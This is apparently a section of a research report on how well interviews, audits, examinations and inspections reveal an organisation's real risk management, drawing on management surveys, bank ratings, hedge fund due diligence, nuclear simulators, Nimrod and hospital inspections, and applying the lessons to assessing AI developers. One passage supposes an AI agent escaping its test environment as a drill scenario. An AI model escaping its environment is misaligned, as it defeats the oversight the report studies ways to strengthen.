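A business student interviewed a factory manager by phone for about 50 minutes. Factory managers were senior enough to have an overview but still close to the daily work. The student asked open questions, such as how the firm promotes people, because a yes-or-no question about promoting by length of service would hint at the right answer. The student then asked for recent examples until they had enough detail to place the firm on a scoring grid.

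On performance tracking, for instance, the student asked how the manager tracked production, which indicators the factory used and how often it measured them. The student also asked who saw the results and whether a visitor walking through the factory could tell how it was doing. The grid describes scores of 1, 3 and 5, and the last column lists real firms that received them.

| Score | What the grid describes | A firm with this score |
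|---|---|---|
| 1 | The measures do not directly show whether the firm is meeting its overall goals, and some processes go untracked | The manager looked at reports only when output seemed too low, and had last asked for them about eight months earlier |
| 3 | The firm formally tracks most key indicators, and senior managers oversee this | Every product had a bar code and the firm tracked indicators throughout production, but it did not tell workers the results |
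| 5 | The firm tracks performance continuously and shows it to all staff | Screens by every production line showed progress towards the daily target, and the manager even stamped achievements on the canteen napkins |

All three managers could truthfully have said yes if asked whether they tracked performance. The interviewer learned about the eight months only by asking a follow-up question. The grid also gives a higher score if ordinary workers can see the figures, which a manager trying to impress might not think to mention.

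The managers did not know that anyone was scoring them. A Stanford ethics committee approved this mild deception, and the researchers sent managers an explanation afterwards. The student interviewers didn't know how well the firm was doing either. Bloom, Genakos and colleagues explain in *Management practices across firms and countries* (2011) that they chose firms too small for the business press to cover, so that interviewers would have no preconceptions. Otherwise an interviewer who knew that a firm was very profitable might have taken a vague answer as a sign of competence.

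The researchers also corrected for differences between interviews. Interviewers in the 2004 round each spoke to more than 50 firms on average, enough to tell harsh scorers from generous ones. Timing and seniority also affected the scores, with senior managers on Friday mornings scoring highest and junior managers on Monday afternoons lowest. Someone who interviews one company once can't make corrections like these.

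### Would another interviewer give the same score?

A second person listened silently to almost three-quarters of the interviews and also scored them. *The New Empirical Economics of Management* (Bloom, Lemos and colleagues, 2014), a review of the survey's first decade, reports a correlation of 0.887 between the two sets of scores. That is very high, but both people heard the same answers, as in the SPICE trials.

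In the harder test, a different interviewer spoke to a different manager at the same firm, usually in another factory. The two scores correlated at 0.734 across 64 firms in the 2004 round and 0.51 across 222 firms in later rounds. By the formula used earlier for AI developers, the 95% intervals are roughly 0.60 to 0.83 and 0.41 to 0.60, so the drop is probably not just chance. The second figure is safer to use because it comes from the larger sample. It may slightly understate how reliable the interview is for a single site, since two factories in the same firm can have different practices.

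A correlation of 0.51 is good for one interview. In the survey of US nuclear plants, an average would need questionnaires from about 18 workers to be that reliable. Interviewing more than one manager increases reliability. If each interview has a reliability of 0.51, the average of two has a reliability of 0.68 and the average of four 0.81.

Scores for single practices were much less dependable. Bloom and Van Reenen estimate that measurement error accounted for 42% of the variation in these scores, compared with 25% for a firm's average across all 18 practices. Relying on the average loses little in manufacturing, because a firm good at one practice tends to be good at the others. It would be riskier with a company like Elm, the invented AI developer that did four things well but neglected agent monitoring.

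The review by Bloom and colleagues also mentions two comparisons of phone scores with visits to the factories. At 23 British aerospace firms, the phone scores correlated at 0.89 with scores from face-to-face interviews with other employees. In India, the correlation with consultants' evaluations was only 0.40 and fell just short of statistical significance.

### Do better-run firms get higher scores?

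Interviewers could agree with each other and still only be measuring how well managers talk, so Bloom and Van Reenen compared the scores with productivity, which they calculated from company accounts. A firm three-quarters of the way up the management ranking was between 3.2% and 7.5% more productive than one a quarter of the way up, depending on what else they adjusted for. Firms at the same two points in the productivity ranking differed by 32%, so management scores accounted for between a tenth and a quarter of that gap. In a later, larger dataset, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 15% higher productivity.

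Firms with higher scores also tended to have higher profits and faster sales growth. The evidence on survival is much weaker. Firms with low scores were more likely to go bankrupt in the year after the interview, but only eight firms did, so the result could have been different if a couple of other firms had gone bankrupt instead.

A manager whose firm is thriving might describe everything more favourably. Bloom and Van Reenen tested this by checking whether scores were higher at firms whose productivity had recently improved, since psychologists have found that recent changes affect people's answers more than long-standing conditions do. They found no significant relationship, which makes this bias less likely to explain the results but doesn't rule it out.

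Successful firms may also be better able to afford good management. An experiment in India addressed this by giving randomly chosen textile factories free consulting to help them adopt the kind of practices on the grid. According to the 2014 review, productivity rose by about 20%, and the extra profit in the first year was $325,000, compared with a market price of $200,000 for the advice. So the practices seem to improve performance, at least in factories that start out badly run. The experiment is good evidence for the content of the grid, but weaker evidence about how accurately a phone call can score it.

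The method worked in hospitals too. Researchers interviewed managers and doctors at 100 British hospitals and scored how well each was managed. After adjustment for patients' risk, a management score one standard deviation higher went with a death rate about one percentage point lower, for example 16% rather than 17%. The Leapfrog scores, which American hospitals gave themselves, had no relationship with death rates. Self-grading may explain the difference, but the studies also covered different patients in different countries.

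The grid produced misleading scores in at least one country. When Rasul and Rogger used the method on the Nigerian civil service, they compared organisations' management scores with records of 4,721 projects, such as dams, roads and boreholes. Organisations with higher scores were less likely to complete their projects successfully. Rasul and Rogger's preferred explanation is that close monitoring discouraged civil servants who already wanted to do a good job. Whatever the reason, careful interviewing could not make up for a grid in which the wrong practices earned high scores.

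### What a tick-box version kept and lost

An interview cost about $400, including fixed costs, by the 2014 review's estimate, and $300 to $500 by the 2021 review's. That is far less than the $300,000 that even a limited audit of an AI developer might cost, but interviewing thousands of firms is still expensive. The researchers therefore worked with the US Census Bureau on a form with closed questions about similar practices. The bureau sent it to more than 40,000 factories as part of a legally compulsory survey, and 85% replied.

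Factories that scored higher on the cheaper version were more productive, even compared with other factories owned by the same firm. Scur, Ohlmacher and colleagues (2024), in *The international empirics of management*, found that higher scores went with higher productivity in all 13 countries where they could check, from Denmark to Pakistan.

Unlike the interview, the form doesn't check whether people use the practices they report. Scur and colleagues point out that it can record which indicators a manager has, but not how many the manager regularly looks at. The manager who had not asked for a report in eight months could have scored quite well on it. Scores from different countries are also harder to compare. When researchers read closed questions aloud to managers in Eastern Europe and Central Asia, they found more measurement error than in the original interviews.

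Closed questions did badly in the hospital and supplier examples but better here, most likely because a factory gained nothing by exaggerating to a statistics office, as in the Israeli survey of cyberattacks. The questions were also about specific routines, which a factory manager knows well. The explanation about incentives is an inference, because none of these studies kept the questions the same and varied what the respondent stood to gain. If it is right, a tick-box form can be useful for research but stop working once a regulator or customer acts on the answers.

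### Managers can describe their firms but not rate them

At the end of the interview, the students asked managers to rate how well their firm was managed overall, leaving themselves out of it to avoid false modesty. Bloom, Dorgan and colleagues (2007), in *Management Practice & Productivity*, give the results from a round of more than 4,000 firms. The ratings did not correlate well with either the interview scores or the firms' business performance, in any region. The 2014 review plots the ratings against productivity and finds no relationship at all. (The earlier report gives the scale as 1 to 5 and the review as 1 to 10.)

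This result is striking because the same managers had just described, in the same conversation, practices that did track productivity. They knew what went on in their own factories, but apparently not how it compared with other factories, which most of them had little chance to see. An organisation that assesses its own maturity level has to make the same kind of comparison.

A study from China seems to suggest the opposite. In *Do CEOs Know Best?*, Bloom, Cheng and colleagues (2018) put 16 questions about management practices to the chief executive, a few managers and several workers at each of 906 manufacturers. The table shows how well each group's scores correlated with two measures of the firm's results.

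| Who answered | Value added per employee | Profit as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 0.144 | 0.108 |
| Middle or senior manager | 0.094 | 0.042 |
| Worker | 0.077 | 0.008 |
| Average of everyone at the firm | 0.161 | 0.061 |

Chief executives gave the most informative answers of any single group, but all the correlations are weak. The chief executives' correlation of 0.144 converts to a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, using the same method as for the safety climate results. That is about the same as for the easy question in the earlier example. Chief executives' answers were more closely correlated with productivity than managers' answers were, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. The difference for profit is clearer. Chief executives also know more about the firm's profits than workers do, which may have influenced their answers.

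The two findings are compatible because the researchers asked for different things. In China they asked what the firm does, practice by practice, and calculated the score themselves. The managers whose answers did not track performance had to judge for themselves how well their firm was run. So an assessor should ask people to describe what happens and let someone who has seen other organisations judge it.

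The Chinese results also complicate the case for surveying staff, since workers' answers were no better a guide to productivity and profit than their boss's. But workers who know little about productivity or profit may still know whether colleagues skip safety checks.

In China, Bloom and colleagues chose interviewees at random from staff lists provided by the firms. The World Bank had given up on a similar plan because managers kept referring workers with favourable opinions. Bloom and colleagues also found that the link between scores and performance was generally weaker at firms where people disagreed about the practices. Disagreement between interviewees is therefore a reason to trust a score less and to ask more questions.

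### Evidence from job interviews

Employers have tested interviews even more thoroughly, because they can see how the people they hire turn out. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions about the job and the interviewer scores the answers by a fixed scheme. An unstructured interview is a free conversation followed by an overall impression. Sackett and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, reanalysed decades of studies. They estimated that structured interviews have an average correlation of 0.42 with later job performance, the highest of any method they compared, and unstructured interviews 0.19.

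These correspond to likelihood ratios of about 1.8 and 1.3, using the same conversion as for the Chinese result. Both ratios include a correction for errors in how employers rate performance, so they make interviews look somewhat better than they are. The difference between them is still large, given that both kinds of interviewer talk to the same sort of candidate.

Unstructured interviews can also give people unjustified confidence. In *Belief in the Unstructured Interview* (2013), Dana, Dawes and Peterson asked students to predict other students' grades from background information such as past grades, with or without an interview. In some interviews, the person answering secretly used a random rule to choose their answers. People made worse predictions with an interview than without one, and interviewers were just as confident in their impressions after random answers as after real ones.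 In another study, participants said they would rather have a random interview than none.

These were students predicting grades, and few things predict future grades better than past ones. An expert who questions an AI developer's engineers should be better at spotting nonsense. But feeling that you know a company isn't evidence that you do, and an assessor who is charmed in an interview may give too little weight to a safety test result.

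The World Management Survey falls between the two kinds of job interview. It fixes the topics and the scoring but leaves the follow-up questions to the interviewer. This also seems the right compromise for interviewing AI developers, because they could easily rehearse answers to a completely fixed script, and a free conversation would be hard to score.

### What would not carry over to AI developers

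An assessor of AI developers could easily copy parts of the method, such as asking for recent examples, having a second person score the recording and choosing interviewees from a staff list. The conditions that made the results trustworthy are much harder to reproduce.

The grid relied on a consensus among consultants and industry experts about good practice, which the researchers then checked against results. They left out subjects such as innovation, pricing and strategy because they did not feel able to judge what was better or worse. Much of what matters about AI safety resembles those subjects. People mostly agree that a developer should test its models and investigate surprising results, but they agree much less about what result should stop a release. A grid could give high scores to practices that turn out not to help, or even to do harm, as the Nigerian example shows.

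Nobody could find such a mistake in the usual way either, because developers publish no annual figure for how close they came to a catastrophe, and there are too few developers to compare. It is also difficult to correct for harsh or generous interviewers, because there are too few developers for anyone to do interviews at 50 different ones. Developers' predictions of their own test results might provide a faster check. The same research group has found that better-managed firms also forecast their own turnover more accurately.

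Blind scoring would be almost impossible, because anyone who knows enough to question OpenAI's engineers has heard of OpenAI and probably has an opinion of it. A second scorer could work from a transcript without names, but the technical details would often identify the company. Hiding the scoring grid from the developers would not work for long either. The World Management Survey can publish its questions and scoring online because factory managers have no reason to look them up, but AI developers would have a reason.

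This is because little depended on the score. The researchers promised managers a report and kept the firms' names confidential. The manager who admitted not looking at a production report for eight months lost nothing by saying so. An engineer who admits the same about alerts from a safety monitor could delay a release or give a regulator grounds to block it.

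## Do interviews still work when the answers have consequences?

A bank's executives have a lot to lose when government examiners visit, unlike the factory managers in the World Management Survey. US examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and a poor rating can raise the price of the bank's deposit insurance or stop it from merging with another bank. The executives therefore want to seem competent. Banks also fail often enough for researchers to check whether the examiners were right.

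### How examiners rate a bank's management

The rating is called CAMELS after its six parts: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The management part comes close to a score for risk understanding. FDIC's *Management* (2025), a section of the US deposit insurer's examination manual, bases it on whether directors and managers can "identify, measure, monitor, and control" the bank's risks.

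A lead examiner and a team read the bank's documents, evaluate its loans and meet its managers. The manual tells them to consider whether the bank admits losses promptly, follows its own policies and has kept its past commitments to supervisors. The team has a legal right to examine the bank thoroughly. If executives refuse access to records or staff, the manual treats this as a possible sign of fraud or insolvency.

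Executives' decisions largely determine a bank's results, so the other five parts strongly influence the management rating. But the manual warns examiners not to rely on results alone, since a good economy can hide weak management and a local slump can hurt a well-run bank. If one executive dominates the bank and controls what the board learns, examiners should take this into account even when the finances look healthy.

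### Do examiners learn anything new?

DeYoung, Flannery and colleagues (1998), in *The Informational Advantage of Specialized Monitors*, tested whether bank examiners find out things that investors don't know. They predicted each bank's overall rating from its public accounts, and the most likely rating was correct 79% of the time. They used the gap between the actual and predicted ratings as a measure of examiners' private information. If the accounts pointed to a 2 and the examiners gave a 3, the examiners had presumably found something bad. They then checked whether investors later demanded more interest for lending to the bank's parent company, which would mean that investors had come to see it as riskier.

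Bad news from a recent bank examination predicted, up to nine months ahead, that investors would charge a higher premium for risk. Within the same quarter, a one-standard-deviation increase in bad news was associated with a rise in the premium of about 0.28 percentage points, or 13% of its average. Good news had no predictive value, probably because banks announce it themselves. An outside assessor of AI developers would also be most useful for finding bad news.

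The published version, *The Information Content of Bank Exam Ratings and Subordinated Debt Prices* (DeYoung, 2001), also concluded that examinations produce valuable information that prices do not immediately reflect. It added that investors consider how regulators are likely to respond to a problem.

Ratings are also related to bank failures. In *Supervising Failing Banks*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) followed around 10,000 banks from 2000 to 2023, and about 550 of them failed. The table shows how often examiners gave each overall rating.

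| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks that survived | 33% | 57% | 7% | 2% | 1% |
| Failing banks, last five years | 6% | 46% | 12% | 13% | 24% |
| Failing banks, last year | 1% | 6% | 6% | 17% | 70% |

In the year before a bank failed, 87% of its ratings were 4 or 5, compared with 3% among surviving banks. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 29, compared with 1.6 for staff surveys of safety climate. But this overstates how well examiners predict failure, because supervisors usually decide when to close a failing bank. Over longer periods, Correia and colleagues found that simple financial measures predicted failure better than the ratings did. About half of the ratings in the five years before failure were still 1 or 2.

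The banks' own accounts give more direct evidence of what examiners contribute. Banks report their finances to regulators every quarter and can revise the figures later. Revisions became much more common during and just after an examination. After an examination in its last year, a failing bank had a 30% chance of lowering its reported equity (the cushion that absorbs losses) and a 2% chance of raising it.

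Some banks alternate between state examiners and stricter federal ones on a fixed schedule. After examiners looked at their loans, these banks revised answers they had already given regulators. Revisions rose more after federal examinations than after state ones, so the examiners probably caused at least some of them.

None of these studies separates what examiners learn by talking from what they learn by reading. *Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It used a model to predict the ratings of 2,593 companies that own banks, then measured how far examiners' ratings were from the predictions. The average gap was about 0.22 of a grade. It was 0.027 of a grade larger when examiners visited than when they worked remotely, and this difference was mostly at privately held banks, about which outsiders know less.

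An on-site visit therefore seems to add a little, and some of what it adds could come from records rather than conversation. The model explained 70% to 80% of the variation in ratings, but it used past ratings, which contain what earlier examiners found on their visits, so this result doesn't show that outsiders could do most of the examiners' work from public data.

### How much depends on the examiner

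Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024), in *Noisy Experts?*, studied banks that rotate between examiners more or less at random. They estimate that a healthy bank that deserves a 2 has a 4.2% chance of getting a 3 or worse, and a 5% chance of getting a 1, because of the examiner it happens to get. About one such bank in eleven therefore gets the wrong rating.

Management accounted for about half the weight in the overall rating, although it is highly subjective. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that examiners may overrate what they learn face to face, as psychologists have found people tend to do.

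Still, examiners' judgement added some information, because the part of the rating that financial data could not explain predicted how the bank's existing loans would perform. A bad rating pushes a bank to become safer, so an accurate warning can look mistaken if it is judged by what later happens to the whole bank. Testing ratings against existing loans avoids this problem. An accurate warning about an AI developer could also look mistaken if the developer improved its safeguards after a poor assessment.

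*Weighted Noise*, a revised version of the same paper, reports that examiners beat a simple model based on hard data, while machine-learning models beat the examiners on narrow forecasting tasks. Moderately limiting the weight examiners could give to subjective parts made the ratings more accurate.

The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 is a reason not to set limits that are too strict. According to Agarwal and colleagues, examiners had given its management a 3, which is below satisfactory, and every other part a satisfactory 2. Published accounts disagree about the bank's overall rating, which Agarwal and colleagues give as 3 and Correia and colleagues as 2.

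In May 2026, US regulators proposed giving that judgement less influence. Current rules give management "special consideration" in the overall rating. The proposal in the Federal Register (2026) would end this and generally reserve poor management ratings for weaknesses that create material financial risk. It would also remove a bank's responsiveness to auditors and supervisors from the list of factors examiners consider.

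The regulators reasonably want to stop examiners from downgrading banks over paperwork. But they acknowledge that the ratings might become less informative and that banks might neglect risks that only become serious later. A similar rule for AI developers would be more dangerous, because assessors would have nothing like a bank's capital and loan losses to rely on instead.

### The interview that approved Paul Flowers

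British regulators approved Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister, as chair of the Co-operative Bank. Moore (2014), in *Co-op Bank boss Paul Flowers was right choice at the time*, reports that a three-man panel led by Clive Adamson made the decision after interviewing him for 90 minutes. The bank nearly collapsed in 2013.

Parliament's Treasury Committee questioned Flowers that November. Its chair, Andrew Tyrie, asked him for the bank's total assets, and Flowers said about £3 billion. The correct figure was £47 billion. According to a UK Parliament transcript, Tyrie later told Adamson that Flowers's answers to "some very basic questions" had been enough to reveal the problem.

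Adamson said that approving Flowers had not been a mistake given the information available then. That defence is only partly convincing, because an interviewer can get more information by asking for it. The panel could not have asked Flowers about work he had yet to do, but it could have given him the bank's latest accounts and asked him to explain where the bank might lose money.

The Treasury Committee (2014) investigated why the bank's attempt to buy branches from Lloyds had failed, and published its conclusions that October. Tyrie said that Flowers "lacked any of the requisite financial services experience" to chair a bank, according to The Grocer. The Independent reported that the committee did not consider Flowers a reliable witness and that Tyrie would criticise apparent shortcomings in the regulator's supervision of the bank.

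People who worked with Flowers had formed a better impression. In UK Parliament's *Corrected Transcript of Oral Evidence*, a former deputy chair recalled that a review had found him a very good chairman who led the board effectively. Andrew Bailey, another senior regulator, found him "pompous" and lacking a financial background, but said fellow directors regarded him as effective (The Herald). Flowers may well have been good at running meetings, but neither his manner nor his colleagues' approval showed whether he understood the bank's risks.

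This case shows that a senior panel can interview a candidate for an hour and a half and either miss a basic lack of knowledge or not mind it. We can't tell from one notorious case how often approval interviews go wrong.

### Checking what hedge fund managers say

Hedge funds are lightly regulated investment funds for institutions and wealthy people. Before investing, some clients pay a specialist firm to investigate the fund (due diligence). The fund's manager wants the client's money and so has a reason to give reassuring answers.

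*Trust and Delegation* (Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues, 2009) studied 444 reports on hedge funds from a major due-diligence firm. In 21% of cases the fund had misrepresented its past legal or regulatory problems, and in 28% it had made incorrect or unverifiable statements about other subjects. These included past performance and how much money the fund managed, according to NYU Stern's *New Research Reveals that One in Five Hedge Funds Misrepresent Funds*. The 28% may include funds whose statements were true but could not be verified.

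Some managers gave wrong answers about legal problems even though lawsuits and regulatory penalties often leave public records that an investigator could look up. They may have hoped that nobody would check, or thought a settled case wasn't worth mentioning.

Asking a fund manager questions is useful even when the record is available. Comparing the answers with the record shows how reliable the manager's other answers are likely to be, including those that nobody can check. For example, a manager who hides a lawsuit may also hide a trading loss.

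Funds that misrepresented themselves were more likely to have had legal or regulatory problems, and so were funds that didn't use a major auditor or that set the prices of their own holdings. Part of the link with misrepresentation may be automatic, since only a fund with a past problem can conceal it. Better evidence comes from a risk score that Brown and colleagues built from information in the reports. The score predicted which funds would later fail, even in data they had not used to build it. It combined several warning signs, so this doesn't prove that misstatements alone predict failure.

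The funds in the study were also not typical, because clients usually ordered a report after a fund had performed well and attracted money. *Trust and delegation* (Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues, 2012), the published version of the study, corrected for this selection and still found that riskier funds were more likely to perform poorly and disappear. Investors did not seem to respond to the risks when choosing funds. An AI developer's customers could likewise ignore an accurate assessment of the developer if they cared only about how capable its models were.

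### Why it rarely helps to watch for signs of lying

An assessor who can't check an answer may try to judge whether the person seems honest. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined studies in which 24,483 people tried to distinguish lies from truths without special training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

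People judging whether statements were honest accepted 61% of true statements but also believed 53% of lies. The likelihood ratio for a statement that seems honest is therefore 61/53, or about 1.15, slightly worse than the 1.19 for the easy question about whether a developer tests its models. People who were highly motivated to be believed also tended to look more deceptive, so when a lot depends on the interview, an honest engineer who is worried about delaying a release could easily seem deceptive.

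Interviewers do much better when they have evidence and don't reveal it too early. Suppose the police have a suspect's fingerprints from a stolen bag. If they mention the fingerprints at once, a guilty suspect can claim to have moved the bag while looking for something else. If they first ask for a description of the whole visit, and then ask whether the suspect touched any bags, a guilty suspect may deny it and contradict the evidence. An innocent suspect who did move the bag will probably say so.

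Hartwig and colleagues (2006), in *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews*, taught this technique to some police trainees and then had trainees question people who had or had not committed a mock theft. Those who had learned it distinguished liars from truthful people with 85% accuracy, compared with 56% for the others. If they were equally accurate with both groups, 85% accuracy implies a likelihood ratio of almost 6. Real suspects have more at stake and more time to prepare, so the advantage may be smaller in practice.

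An assessor of an AI developer could obtain a month of alerts from a safety monitor, then ask an engineer, without showing them the log, how many alerts there were and what the team did about them. A wrong answer would not prove dishonesty, because the engineer could have forgotten, counted differently or never looked at the alerts. If they never looked, that would be as important to know as dishonesty. So the assessor should then show the engineer the log and ask about the difference.

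The technique requires records that the assessor obtained independently, and it works less well if staff know which records the assessor has. It also can't expose a false statement about something that left no trace. But the same kind of check probably explains much of what bank examiners and hedge fund investigators achieve. They can compare what people tell them with loans, accounts or legal records, so they don't have to be good at reading faces.

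### Testing operators directly

Records can't show what people would do in an emergency that has never happened, so nuclear regulators test the people who run reactors. In the United States, each operator needs a personal licence, which requires passing a written examination and an operating test. Licensed operators must then take an operating test every year and a written examination at least every two years.

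Part of the operating test takes place in a simulator, a working copy of the control room. Examiners make equipment fail without telling the crew what has gone wrong, and watch whether the operators notice, work out the cause and respond correctly. A confident manner doesn't help an operator who misreads the instruments, and the examiners don't have to rely on the operators' account of how they would behave.

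People can still cheat. In 1981 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission examined operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where one reactor had partly melted down two years earlier and the owner wanted to restart the other. Two shift supervisors cheated on the written papers and were caught because their answers were so similar. The commission made the operators take new examinations. Copying is harder in a simulator, where the examiner can see who does what, but a crew that learns the scenario in advance can still rehearse it.

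The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island had already shown that even honest candidates can do well on tests and still be unprepared for a real accident. The presidential commission on the accident found that the plant's licence candidates had scored above the national average on the regulator's examinations and operating tests. But their training simulator could not reproduce what the operators saw that day, when one instrument indicated that the reactor had plenty of water while falling pressure meant that it was losing water. The operators believed the wrong instrument and cut back the emergency cooling.

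An assessor could set a similar exercise for an AI developer, such as finding and stopping an agent that has escaped from its test environment. Staff who had only memorised the right answers would probably struggle. But the exercise would have the same limitation as the simulator.

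## How does an organisation pass an assessment without the understanding?

Most assessors read documents, listen to statements and make visits, and few put staff in a simulator. An organisation can satisfy most assessors without understanding its risks, often without anyone trying to deceive them.

Meyer and Rowan (1977) gave the classic explanation in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They argued that organisations adopt many of their departments, policies and committees because society expects a proper organisation to have them. These structures bring legitimacy and money whether or not they help with the work. When the structures get in the way, organisations separate them from the work, which is called decoupling. The organisations then rely on what Meyer and Rowan call a "logic of confidence and good faith" instead of inspection.

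Leapfrog's hand-washing measure recorded whether a hospital had a protocol, so it could not have detected this. Decoupling is a particular problem for assessors because they mostly examine the formal structure, which exists to satisfy outsiders.

Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, apply a similar idea to accidents. "Safety work" means activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, such as risk assessments and safety meetings. The "safety of work" is the prevention of injury. Because the safety of work is extremely hard to measure, organisations offer evidence of safety work instead. Rae and Provan even call safety work primarily a performance.

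In *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, a talk to Australian inspectors, Provan and Rae (2020) explained that companies write some documents because an inspector will ask for them. Provan had seen a 26-page method statement for spraying weeds with a non-toxic spray. They accept that some safety work prevents accidents, but say it is very hard to show which work does.

### The same answer from every company

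The easiest way to look competent is to adopt a standard that everybody accepts. US chemical companies did this in 1989 with the Responsible Care programme, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. Members of the main trade association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

The codes required companies to take certain actions but didn't specify the results. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association had never expelled a company for failing to meet the codes.

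King and Lenox compared members with other chemical firms from 1987 to 1996, using data on 3,606 factories and about 1,500 firms. They took the toxic emissions that factories reported to the US environmental regulator, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and adjusted for the size and type of factory. Members tended to pollute more than similar non-members. After the programme began, the annual rate at which firms cut emissions rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members, but by only about 2 points among members.

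This doesn't prove that Responsible Care slowed its members down. Members also improved more slowly relative to their part of the industry, but that difference was no longer significant once the analysis adjusted for lasting differences between firms. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. The codes also covered subjects other than emissions, such as emergency planning. But there was no sign that the programme made members cut emissions faster.

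A shared standard can also make it harder to tell companies apart. King and Lenox argue that companies left to themselves would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could learn something from the differences, but that Responsible Care created a "smoke screen" by making the responses look alike. Similarly, employers in Spence's job market can't use a qualification to distinguish between applicants if they all have it.

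The industry later changed the programme. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the industry's reply that it had replaced the old codes and introduced a mandatory security programme with outside verification. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal government report credited the research with a direct role in the reform.

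### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave (2017) explained in a speech that the crew could not reach the fire and no automatic extinguisher covered that area. He had led the official inquiry and written its report, the UK government's *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

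The Nimrod had a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The defence company BAE Systems wrote the first two parts and a Ministry of Defence team wrote the third. Another company, QinetiQ, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

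Many of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. As a result, the safety case became a "documentary rather than analytical exercise", according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. Staff searched old records for evidence that the aircraft was safe instead of working out how it could catch fire.

BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", according to the summary of the review in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*. The fire risk from the hot pipe had its own entry, Hazard H73, but nobody assessed it properly. The review concluded that proper skill and care would have revealed the danger and prevented the accident.

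If a questionnaire had asked whether the Nimrod had a safety case and an independent adviser, the ministry could truthfully have answered yes to both. An assessor would have learned much more by choosing a few hazards from the list and asking an engineer to explain what could cause each one and what would stop it.

Lord Cullen, who led an earlier inquiry into a rail crash, had said that safety cases were meant to be "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves". The British Military Aviation Authority's manual on safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, now has a chapter on common pitfalls that uses the Nimrod as an example. This should help, though people could learn to avoid the listed pitfalls without thinking any harder about the aircraft.

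Some organisations write things that are untrue. The London Review of Books article compares the Nimrod case with that of a butcher whose false food-safety plan had passed inspection.

### Who speaks to the assessor

An organisation can also choose who answers the questions, as Chinese managers did when the World Bank tried to survey their workers. A company can do this less obviously by putting forward its safety specialists, who know the vocabulary and have met assessors before.

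These specialists may have less influence on the work than an assessor would assume. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, studied safety professionals at work and found that they often couldn't state an objective for their tasks. They concentrated on administration and on demonstrating safety to others, and struggled to get physical changes made. Line managers' objectives took priority over their advice. An AI developer's safety team may be different because its members often run the tests themselves, but they may have just as little say over a release.

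A well-chosen spokesperson can get through an assessment without lying if the assessors are unprepared. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the misleading impression that it had properly completed its part of the Nimrod safety case. The customer failed to ask intelligent questions, according to Human Factors 101. BAE would have found it hard to give a reassuring answer if the customer had asked how many hazards were still open.

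### Hospitals during inspection week

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, inspects them every 18 to 36 months without telling them the date. But according to AcademyHealth, staff know when the inspectors are there, the visit lasts about a week, and hospitals often train employees in "survey readiness".

Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, tested whether patients do better during these inspections. They studied older and disabled patients insured by Medicare at 1,984 hospitals. The table shows the share who died within 30 days of admission, for inspection weeks and for the three weeks before and after. The last column adjusts for differences between patients and gives the 95% interval in brackets.

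| | Other weeks | Inspection weeks | Adjusted difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hospitals | 7.21% | 7.03% | −0.12 (−0.22 to −0.01) |
| Major teaching hospitals | 6.41% | 5.93% | −0.38 (−0.74 to −0.03) |

The researchers also repeated the comparison with 1,000 random sets of inspection dates. The real drop in deaths was larger than 99.5% of the differences they got from the random dates, so it probably wasn't a coincidence.

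The effect is small, but the surrounding weeks included 1,462,339 admissions. If hospitals had kept up the same improvement in those weeks, about 1,750 fewer patients would have died (the interval runs from about 150 to 3,200).

Nobody knows exactly what changed. Infections with the bacterium *C. difficile* and the study's other measures of safety did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that staff were more vigilant because people were watching them, and the effect faded soon after the inspectors left, according to Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny*. The Joint Commission told hospitals to work out what they do differently during the week of an inspection and do it all year (Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient mortality drops during inspections*).

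So inspectors seem to see a slightly better hospital than most patients get. The care that week is real, and the staff evidently know how to provide it, but an assessor who wants to know what normally happens would be somewhat misled. An organisation that knows the inspection date could also repair equipment, rehearse answers or postpone risky jobs.

Sometimes a surprise visit isn't possible. Provan and Rae describe crews who maintain roadside water pipes and are so hard to find that even their own company has to phone the supervisor first. At an AI developer, an assessor could partly get around this by asking for monitoring records from before anyone knew about the visit.

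### Auditors paid by the plants they audit

An assessor who depends on the company for income has a reason to accept poor evidence. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential for pollution must have an outside auditor measure their emissions three times a year. The factories chose and paid these auditors.

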